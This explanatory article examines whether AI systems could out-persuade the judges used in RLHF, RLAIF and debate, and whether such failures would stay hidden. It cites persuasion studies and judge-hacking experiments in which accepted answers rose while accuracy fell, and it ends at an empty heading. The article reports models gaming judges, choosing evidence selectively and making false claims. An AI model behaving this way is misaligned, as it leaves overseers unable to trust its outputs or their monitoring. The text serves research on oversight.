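# Superhuman persuasion and whether oversight by judges hides its own failures

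## What it means to oversee an AI through a judge, and to fail unseen

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to convince an audience more reliably than any human could, whether or not the claim is true. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, because many alignment methods rely on a judge, a person or model that decides which output earns a reward or which debater wins. One objection to all of these methods is that a capable enough system could convince any judge of falsehoods, and that the overseers (the people who run the training and decide whether it is working) would not notice because they measure success by the judge's verdicts.

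The objection has two parts, that a judge can be fooled and that the failure will go unnoticed, and the first can be true without the second. A judge may accept a false answer that is discovered a week later, when somebody acts on it and the result is plainly wrong. Developers can learn from such errors and correct the training. The worry becomes serious when a judge accepts falsehoods and nothing later exposes them.

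### Why training uses judges

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds that scored well. For some tasks, software can supply the reward. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives the examples of checking a mathematical answer and running a program. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when there is a definitive ground truth to measure the output against. Ground truth is the correct answer, established without relying on the judge's verdict.

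An explanation, a policy recommendation or a summary of a long document rarely has one correct answer. Its quality depends on a combination of accuracy, completeness, organisation and style, which no program can look up. Developers therefore ask a judge to rate the outputs and turn the ratings into the reward. Training a model in this way to produce outputs that a judge rates highly is called approval-based training. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the rating, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another model does. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) describes the hope behind RLAIF that the judge's knowledge will pass to the model in training.

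Leading developers use both kinds of judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve models through "preference selection", and it notes that the grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a fixed rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar split at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rules and test cases grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek writes rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and the model in training applies them, learning to write answers and grade them at the same time. DeepSeek does this so that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its grading. However, a gap in the model's knowledge can then distort the answer and the grade in the same direction.

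A judge is useful only while judging is easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by the help a human can give. At the lowest level, a person can demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image. At the next, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as making a robot do a backflip. Above that, the behaviour is too hard to understand or the flaw too subtle for a person to tell a good result from a bad one, so someone else must point the flaw out. That criticism may itself be mistaken and need criticising, and so on up the levels. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect human feedback to become hard to use for this reason once AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

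### One false sentence before three kinds of judge

Julian Michael, who studies debate as an oversight method, points out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that people struggle to give good feedback on a long AI-written report about policy or science if they do not understand the science themselves. The same problem can arise with a short summary. Suppose a developer is training a model to summarise technical documents, including a 300-page safety study of a chemical storage site. The model's one-page summary is accurate except for one sentence, which says that all forty pressure-relief valves passed their tests. A table in the study's appendix lists three failures, all at low temperature.

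In ordinary RLHF the judge sees a lone answer, or two answers side by side. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to summaries, set out three steps:

1. People compare pairs of summaries of the same text and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the summariser so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

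If the reward model scores summary A at r(A) and summary B at r(B), the difference r(A) − r(B) is its estimate of the log odds that a human evaluator would prefer A. A difference of 2 corresponds to a preference for A about 88% of the time. A summary's accuracy affects these scores only through what evaluators noticed. An evaluator with ten minutes for the valve study may well choose the summary with the clean false sentence over one that mentions three failures and includes a line on test conditions. The reward model learns from that choice, and the third step then makes the summariser more likely to write similar sentences. A language model in the evaluator's place could read the whole appendix in seconds and might catch this mistake, but it would still reward mistakes it cannot recognise.

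In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer before a judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a comparison case for debate. The judge sees two possible answers, one of them correct. The consultant must defend one chosen at random, so half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. Judge and consultant take turns until the judge is ready to decide. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the dishonesty that training might introduce is present from the start because the consultant is told which answer to defend.

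A judge in a consultancy about the valve study might ask whether any valve failed. The consultant answers with a genuine quotation from page 41, which says the valves met the standard at 20 °C, and leaves out the appendix. The judge now has more evidence than the RLHF evaluator had and is probably more confident, but an interested party chose all of the evidence. Many people are in this position daily. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that deciding whether to accept one model's answer has the structure of a consultancy.

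Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. If an answer is too long for the judge to read (Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-page summary on the effects of quantitative easing), the debaters reveal only the parts in dispute.

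That rule suits the valve study well. The opponent shows the judge one row of the appendix table, in which a valve fails at −20 °C, so the judge has to read one line instead of the 300 pages the RLHF evaluator faced. The first debater may reply that the three valves came from a batch that the site never installed. The opponent then has to produce the installation log or lose the point. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. Whether it ends in the truth depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

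The roles in debate and consultancy vary between studies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes an answer and defends it, while a critic looks for faults in that answer and decides whether to agree. Consultancy uses the same proposer without the critic, and no model has to defend a position it disagrees with. A comparison between debate and consultancy therefore depends on whether the consultant was told to argue for a false answer.

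Debate is also mainly a way of producing rewards during training. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can give its answer without an opponent. A user who asks for a summary of the valve study would then get only a summary shaped by the habits that past verdicts had reinforced. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Debate remains a research proposal, and the current practice is to have judges approve single answers.

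### Visible and silent failure

An engineering firm might ask an AI to design a footbridge. If reviewers like the drawings and approve them, but the deck buckles under half its rated load in the first test, their approval no longer matters, because the test has shown everyone on the site that the design fails. The firm can then trace the fault and try again.

Suppose an AI writes a risk assessment for the chemical site that puts the chance of a major leak at 1 in 10,000 per year, when the real chance is 1 in 100. The site's engineers, the regulator and the insurer all read the assessment and sign it. Ten years without a leak would be only weak evidence for the stated figure, because the chance of that is 99.9% if the figure is right and still about 90% at the real risk. The developer's records would show an assessment that every reader approved, which would make it look like a good example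 for further training.

The second case is a silent failure, in which every signal the overseers watch looks as good as it would in a success. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on which signals they watch. An overseer who had paid for an independent recount of the valve tests would have seen a discrepancy in the first month, even if the assessment and signatures had been exactly the same.

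John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that approval-based training tends to produce unseen failures. He compares it to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix bugs. Others stop the program from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers keep meeting the same faults. Wentworth holds that RLHF has the same structure, since it removes the problems that people notice and leaves, or even favours, the ones they overlook. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selection by score will keep overlooked mistakes if they score as well as correct work.

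### The objection as an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a compact version of the worry in a comment beneath Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Yudkowsky imagined a system that outputs English sentences, each of which a human operator rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems, and asked what goes wrong even if the system wants nothing except high ratings. Combined with Wentworth's point about hidden problems, the argument runs as follows:

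1. Training rewards what convinces the judge.
2. A capable enough system can convince the judge of falsehoods.
3. The overseers learn of errors only through the judge.
4. So the failure is silent.

Premise 1 mostly describes approval-based training. It also covers debate, since a debater's reward is the judge's vote. Rewarding what convinces the judge does no harm while the judge is right, because the convincing answer is then the correct one. But Michael and colleagues write that if human annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to *sound* truthful. The premise is false for tasks with an answer key, where software assigns the reward.

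Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that people can no longer reliably recognise good arguments once the search for persuasive ones is intense enough. When OpenAI announced debate, it conceded the weaker point that humans might be poor judges, through bias or limited intelligence, even after the debaters had reduced a dispute to its simplest facts. The argument also doesn't need the phrase "any judge", because it is enough that a system can mislead the particular judge used in its own training on questions that matter.

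Premise 3 concerns how an organisation arranges its checks, which the organisation can change. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) illustrates both the problem and a partial remedy. When a rubric supplies the reward, the rubric score is bound to rise during training, so the rise alone cannot show whether the model improved or learned the rubric's quirks. The researchers therefore had two other language models score the answers again, giving them a reference answer but not the rubric. To do the same for the valve study, someone would first have to read the appendix and write a reference answer.

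Two replies to the objection dispute premise 2. The first is adversarial refutation, the idea behind debate. The system may be persuasive, but an equally able opponent is working to undo the persuasion. Ngo answered Yudkowsky along these lines, hoping that debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments, but granted that it would fail at some point. The second reply is to train the judge to be harder to mislead. Neither reply addresses premise 3. If a falsehood gets past the opponent or the better judge, the overseers' records still show a sound verdict, although a debate transcript at least preserves the losing side's rebuttal for anyone who rereads it.

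Verifiable subclaims, parts of an argument small enough for the judge to check directly without trusting the arguer, weaken both premise 2 and premise 3. Another commenter, William_S, suggested the idea in reply to Yudkowsky, using mathematical proof as the model. A human rates each step without seeing the earlier ones, so a long proof is no harder to rate than a short one. William_S thought it was hard to know whether arguments on arbitrary questions could work the same way. In the valve study, the summary's sentence would become forty claims of the form "valve 17 passed at −20 °C", each of which the judge could check against one table row. Eloquence can do little to make such a claim more convincing, which weakens premise 2. A mismatch between a claim and the table is also evidence of error that doesn't depend on the judge's overall impression, which weakens premise 3.

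Overseers can also target premise 3 alone by checking a sample of verdicts against ground truth from another source. The judge is still just as easy to mislead, but the overseers have a chance of finding out when it has been misled.

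## Why a capable system might convince any judge of a falsehood

Yudkowsky's case for premise 2, that a capable enough system can convince the judge of falsehoods, begins with the machine whose sentences a human operator rates. He assumes that the machine doesn't go wrong in any other way, so it doesn't plan beyond the current round or try to seize the rating button. He argues that the ratings will still stop tracking quality once the search for high ratings goes beyond what the operator can judge.

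Alignment researchers use the term optimisation pressure for how hard a system, or the process that trains it, searches for outputs that score well. Searching here means considering many possible sentences and picking the one likely to score best. Yudkowsky adds that making the machine useful also makes it dangerous. It is worth having only if its sentences get higher ratings than a person's would, and to get them it has to search harder than a person does for whatever the operator rates highly.

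### A limit on human judgement

Yudkowsky attributes the limit to evolution. Some early humans gained by talking others into things that served the talker. Their listeners needed some resistance to this, but they also needed to recognise sound arguments, because acting on those helped them. He expects these pressures to have balanced, so human judgement withstands roughly as much persuasive effort as other humans could apply. He suggests that social media may already exceed that level, since the posts that spread there have been selected from far more competitors for attention than any rumour in a small tribe.

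Yudkowsky doesn't think that people are poor reasoners in general. Ngo's post had endorsed a view from the researchers Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, which Ngo summarised as saying that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments. Yudkowsky replied that if arguments only served to sway people, the ones people find convincing would not help anyone build a spaceship. His premise is therefore that human judgement works well under ordinary pressure and fails under kinds of pressure our ancestors never faced. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the point at which judgement starts to fail, and a modern judge also has written records, statistics and software that those ancestors lacked.

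Yudkowsky compares a strong persuader to a computer attacker. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but doesn't check the input's length. The attacker sends a longer input, and the excess overwrites nearby memory, including the address the processor uses to find its next instruction. By choosing the excess carefully, the attacker can make the processor run any instructions they want. Random inputs would almost never do this, so years of trouble-free ordinary use are weak evidence that the program is safe from an attacker. Likewise, a judge who has done well with answers from people and weaker models may do badly with answers that a powerful search has selected.

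His other example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly writes to one part of a memory chip until a bit flips in a neighbouring part that the program has no permission to change. An engineer who didn't know the trick could read the attack code and see no reason for it to work. Yudkowsky thinks a strong enough search would find similar quirks in the human brain, which is complicated and poorly understood. This is why he calls the failure nearly certain but won't predict what form it will take.

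The comparison fits some judges better than others. An attacker can try millions of inputs on a private copy of a program, whereas a human judge reads a limited number of answers and may grow suspicious. However, the reward model in RLHF and the AI judge in RLAIF will score as many attempts as the developer's budget allows.

### What selecting for high ratings does

Yudkowsky also gives a statistical version of the argument. Let V be the true value of an output and D the judge's error, so that the rating is U = V + D. Choosing the output with the highest U favours a high V, but it also favours a high D. Suppose that V and D are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0. The expected value of an output that the judge has rated u is then

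E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D)).

If V and D both have a variance of 1, an output rated 3 has an expected value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are error. If V has a variance of 1 and D has a variance of 10, an output rated 11 has an expected value of 11 × 1/11 = 1, and the other 10 points are error. Its expected value is still above the average of 0, but there is about a 15% chance that the output is worse than average.

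Under these assumptions, searching harder never does harm. Expected value rises with the rating, but more slowly, so the overseers still gain, though less than they think. Searching harder becomes dangerous once the judge's errors are larger in some cases than in others.

Imagine that the judge's error has a variance of 1 for 999 answers in every 1,000 and a variance of 10 for the remaining one, perhaps because it relies on a statistical method the judge never learned. True value has a variance of 1 in both groups. The formula, applied to each group and weighted by how often each produces a given rating, gives these results:

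| Rating | Share of answers with this rating that come from the error-prone group | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.7 |

Up to a rating of about 5, higher-rated answers are better. Above that, the top ratings increasingly go to the kind of answer this judge is worst at judging, and expected value falls by more than two thirds as the ratings keep rising. A wider search is also more likely to find such answers. A system that considers 20 answers has about a 2% chance of finding at least one, while a system that considers a million will find about a thousand.

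Yudkowsky's example is AltaVista, an early web search engine that, in his simplified history, ranked pages by how often they contained the search term. A search for "omelet" worked well while people wrote web pages for readers. Then spammers learned how the ranking worked and filled pages selling Viagra with the word "omelet". Almost no such pages existed before the ranking gave spammers a reason to write them, so a test on the earlier web would have found little wrong with AltaVista's method.

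### How far the argument reaches

The argument doesn't show how much search is too much. The turning point in the table depends on how rare the error-prone answers are and how large the errors get, and nobody knows either quantity for a real judge.

The argument shows at most that for every judge there is some falsehood the judge would accept, not that a system could convince any judge of any falsehood. It concerns the highest-rated sentence in an enormous set from which the system is free to choose. A judge with the valve table open might never believe that a valve passed at −20 °C when its row records a failure, yet accept a subtle error about how cold the site gets in winter. That is enough to spoil training, but it would be harder for a system to convince its judge of one particular falsehood, such as that a program it had sabotaged was safe.

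Ngo saw Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to work on debate, which he hoped would raise the limit for long enough to help find a more scalable solution. He said he had no strong intuition about whether it would. He also wrote that preventing a disaster only requires reasoning good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than settling every subtle question.

Another commenter doubted that debate could raise the limit much. Go players know the rules and need help only with searching through moves, but people have no agreed rules for argument, so a search for winning arguments will also find the places where human judges depart from their own standards. The commenter thought that alignment would mainly consist of repairing those weaknesses, with debate added on top. William_S's proposal to rate steps one at a time was another way to keep each judgement simple.

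A commenter named Ofer raised the possibility that developers could search less. A system that performs at roughly human level would put no more pressure on a judge than another person does, and many copies of it could still do a great deal of useful work. Ofer also cautioned that human-level and aligned performance may be a much narrower target than a maximal rating won by breaking the operator. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that a program that plays Go just like the master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. The Go example is about exact imitation, though, and a developer who only wanted less pressure could stop training early. The developer would have difficulty knowing when to stop, because the ratings in the table rise on both sides of the turning point.

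### How well AI persuades the public

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to very strange outcomes (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Experiments of that period compared AI with ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

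By June 2026, researchers were comparing AI persuaders with human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

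The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than randomly chosen crowd workers and 5.6 points further than the top performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave almost 15p more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

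Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap in two ways. They invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' own pace, which cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 55 and added a delay of about a minute and a half. Its lead then fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6 points).

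The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Without limits, it made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and with them about 12. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims closely predicted persuasion, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

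The AI succeeded by overwhelming listeners with more facts than they could check, an old technique that it carried out faster than a person can type. Yudkowsky predicted a different kind of success. Nothing in the experiment resembles Rowhammer, an attack that even an expert can read without seeing why it works. But the experiment was a weak test of his argument, because the researchers prompted general-purpose models to provide information and did not train them against anyone's ratings.

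The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and donations showed no lasting difference. This fading matters a good deal for elections but much less for training, because the judge's verdict becomes a reward long before the judge has had time to reconsider.

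### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier study from the same research group, comes closer to testing what happens when someone selects for persuasion. The researchers assigned 76,977 people in Britain to talk with one of 19 models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings the researchers compared with those of human professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims made by the models as accurate.

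The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Prompting a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but with that prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

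One part of the study resembles a small version of Yudkowsky's machine. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For commercial models, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points. Choosing among a dozen replies is a very light search, and the loss of accuracy was correspondingly small, but it was in the direction we would expect from the argument.

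However, the models' persuasiveness did not seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. False claims also had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They found some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product of making so many claims. A different kind of training, in which models imitated earlier successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion unchanged. Selection for persuasion thus mostly did not depend on truth, and a judge who rewards persuasive answers could reward false ones even if no system favoured falsehood.

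### From the laboratory to elections, and to judges

Tadepalli accepts that AI is more persuasive than experts in studies but argues that this advantage does not carry over to the real world. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, so any late swing went against the side that used the most AI. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Foreign influence operations have done no better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

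Some of this evidence is weak. Election results depend on many things besides advertising, advertisements differ from conversations, and the OpenAI report covers older models. The reply rate is more informative because it shows that the chatbots failed before the conversation began. Simon (2026) identifies the same obstacle in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

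Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion broadly to include argument, relationship-building, mass appeals and deception. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional on this definition, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch also notes that a gift of less than £1 may be weak evidence about real donations.

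Linch describes one case that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts performed at the 98th percentile of users, while hired raters in OpenAI's own test had put the model's arguments at about the 78th. The accounts invented personal histories, including one as a trauma counsellor, which ethics rules would forbid in an ordinary experiment. The forum's users had also asked to hear opposing arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

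According to Tadepalli, persuasion is easy in experiments because participants volunteer their attention, read long and detailed messages, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Most of this is also true of a person rating outputs for RLHF. The developer pays human judges to read every answer to the end, and an AI judge has no choice but to do so. The failure of AI persuasion in the midterms is therefore good news for elections but provides little evidence about oversight.

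Altman's forecast has come partly true. In text conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part, AI now persuades better than world-champion debaters. There is little sign elsewhere of the strange outcomes he expected. In an October 2026 post that Tadepalli quotes, Elon Musk described mass persuasion by superintelligent AI as something still to come.

### Falsehoods with a known right answer

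Most of these experiments measured attitudes. A person who comes to favour a tax after talking to an AI has changed position, but there is no answer key to show that the new position is wrong. The judge in the valve study instead has to decide whether a sentence matches a table. To support premise 2, an experiment has to show people accepting false claims.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories as false. In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference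 in size between these two changes could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation".

In the short term, a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut its success in promoting conspiracies by about two thirds. It still had some success, partly because it could choose true facts that gave a false impression, much as the consultant quoted page 41 of the valve study and left out the appendix.

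Participants in that study had no particular reason to be careful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so people were still right more often than not. Human persuaders, who also earned money for success, lowered accuracy only to 62.4%. Participants also grew warier, and Claude's success with wrong answers declined by about 1.6 points with each further question.

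Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how this wariness develops. In their main set-up, participants answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. Participants who learned the correct answer after every conversation came to trust a reliable assistant far more than an unreliable one, following the reliable assistant's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an assistant that was wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

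True claims had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. In the first experiment, participants got 49% of the questions right before any conversation, no better than guessing, on questions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The results therefore describe judges who could not reliably answer the questions themselves, and overseers of very capable systems expect to be in the same position.

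The experiment closest to the judge's job is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). High-school graduates were paid 25 cents for each correct verdict on an AI's answers to university entrance problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The published figures imply that participants accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also read an argument for it, and 47% when they read arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could be chance, but even the group with the lowest rate accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

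In these experiments, laypeople who had a few minutes and were not supposed to look anything up often accepted false answers from an AI, even when they were paid to be right and a correct answer existed. None of the experiments gave an expert judge the source documents and enough time to use them. The persuaders were also under little optimisation pressure, since nearly all were general-purpose models following a prompt, and the strongest search chose among about a dozen replies. Yudkowsky's argument is about a careful judge facing a system that has searched very hard for whatever that judge will approve. The experiments did not test that case, so the support for premise 2 there still comes only from his argument.

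## Why a persuaded judge does not notice the failure

Palod and colleagues had the answer key, so they could tell that their graduates accepted about half of the wrong answers. The graduates did not know which of their verdicts were mistaken. If premise 3 of the objection is right and overseers learn of errors only through the judge, they are in the same position as the graduates. Whether they remain in it depends on what happens to a mistaken verdict after the judge gives it.

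### From one wrong answer to the monitoring chart

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school arithmetic, with other models as judges, and published some of the wrong answers that the judges accepted. In one problem, three children draw pictures. The model correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. In an ordinary training run, that answer passes through five stages:

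1. **Output.** The model writes a fluent solution in which only the last sum is wrong.
2. **Verdict.** The judge reads the problem and the solution, without a reference answer, and has to say Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. Its leaning towards Yes, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.82.
3. **Reward.** The training program takes 0.82 as the reward.
4. **Updated model.** The program compares this reward with those of seven other solutions to the same problem, and makes the model more likely to write solutions like the ones that scored above average.
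5. **Monitoring chart.** The average reward, or the share of answers that the judge accepts, becomes a point on the chart that the team watches to see whether training works.

Nothing after the second stage refers back to the pictures, so a correct solution that scored 0.82 would have had the same effect on the model and the chart.

Suppose that four of the eight solutions, including the wrong one, score 0.82 and the other four score 0.42. The average is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the wrong solution is one standard deviation above the average and the update reinforces it. If the judge had noticed the slip and scored that solution 0.10, the average would have been 0.53 and the wrong solution would have been about 1.7 standard deviations below it. The judge's mistake therefore makes the update reinforce an error that it would otherwise have strongly discouraged, and also raises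 the average shown on the chart from 0.53 to 0.62.

The judge's verdict is both the training signal and the measure of success, so an error in it distorts both in the same way. Similarly, a thermostat that reads five degrees too low heats the room to 25 °C while displaying the 20 °C the owner set. The owner discovers the error by feeling hot, which doesn't depend on the thermostat's reading.

### What a team without an answer key would have seen

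In one of Wang's experiments, the model in training had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the judge had three billion. Both were Qwen models. At each step, the model wrote 64 solutions to training problems and the judge scored them. Wang also regularly tested the model on 200 problems it never trained on. Over 150 steps, the share of those test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

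At the start, about 66 of 200 answers were right, and the judge accepted about 114. At the end, about 50 were right, and it accepted about 182, so at least 132 or so of the answers it accepted were wrong.

A team without an answer key would have seen only the rise from 57% to 91%. The rise was on fresh problems, which developers normally take as evidence that a model has learned something general and not just memorised its training problems. Someone who redid the sums would have found the problem in minutes, but checking the answers for odd formatting would not have helped much, because the accepted errors that Wang inspected were ordinary worked solutions with an arithmetic slip or a wrong set-up.

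Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes down how the two numbers are related. Let a be the model's accuracy, m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

acceptance = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f.

The acceptance rate can rise because the model is right more often, because the judge rejects fewer right answers, or because the judge accepts more wrong ones. The chart shows only the total. A 91% acceptance rate could come from a model that is right 25% of the time and a judge that accepts every right answer and 88% of wrong ones. It could also come from a model that is right 94% of the time and a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

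Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts and made it answer with little reasoning. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence in its single-AI baseline, with much larger models.

Wang trained the half-billion-parameter model against seven judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The model's accuracy on the test problems was 33% before training.

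| Judge (billions of parameters) | Acceptance before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo, 7 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama, 3 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen, 3 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama, 8 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen, 7 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The charts rank these runs in almost exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. A team that tried several judges and kept the model with the highest acceptance would have kept one that got 2% or 9% of the problems right and discarded the only one that had lost no accuracy.

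Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Wang measures depth as the rise in the false acceptance rate divided by the largest possible rise. For the small model, depth was 98% with the smallest Qwen judge, 82% with the middle one and 37% with the largest. Judges of similar size from different families still varied widely, with depths from 37% to 85% among those with seven or eight billion parameters. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training began predicted depth better than its size did (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of model and judge).

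A stronger judge was harder to mislead, but its errors were no easier to see. The largest Qwen judge still accepted 47% of the small model's wrong answers late in training. Its chart also rose by 11 points during a run in which the model learned nothing measurable.

Wang repeated the training with rewards from an answer key instead of a judge. The model with 1.5 billion parameters then gained 5.4 points of accuracy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), which it had not done under any judge. The model with half a billion parameters gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the judges may be due as much to the short training as to the judging, but the short training does not explain the rise in false acceptances.

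These models are tiny by current standards, the subject was school mathematics, and the judges answered in one word without reasoning first. Nothing suggests that the models were trying to persuade anyone. They made fluent mistakes, and training kept the ones the judge missed. The study is therefore weak evidence that a system could convince a careful judge of a falsehood. It is better evidence that a judge's failures can go unnoticed, because the judge's verdicts feed into the chart in the same way whether an accepted error began as a slip or as a deliberate deception.

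### When people give the verdicts

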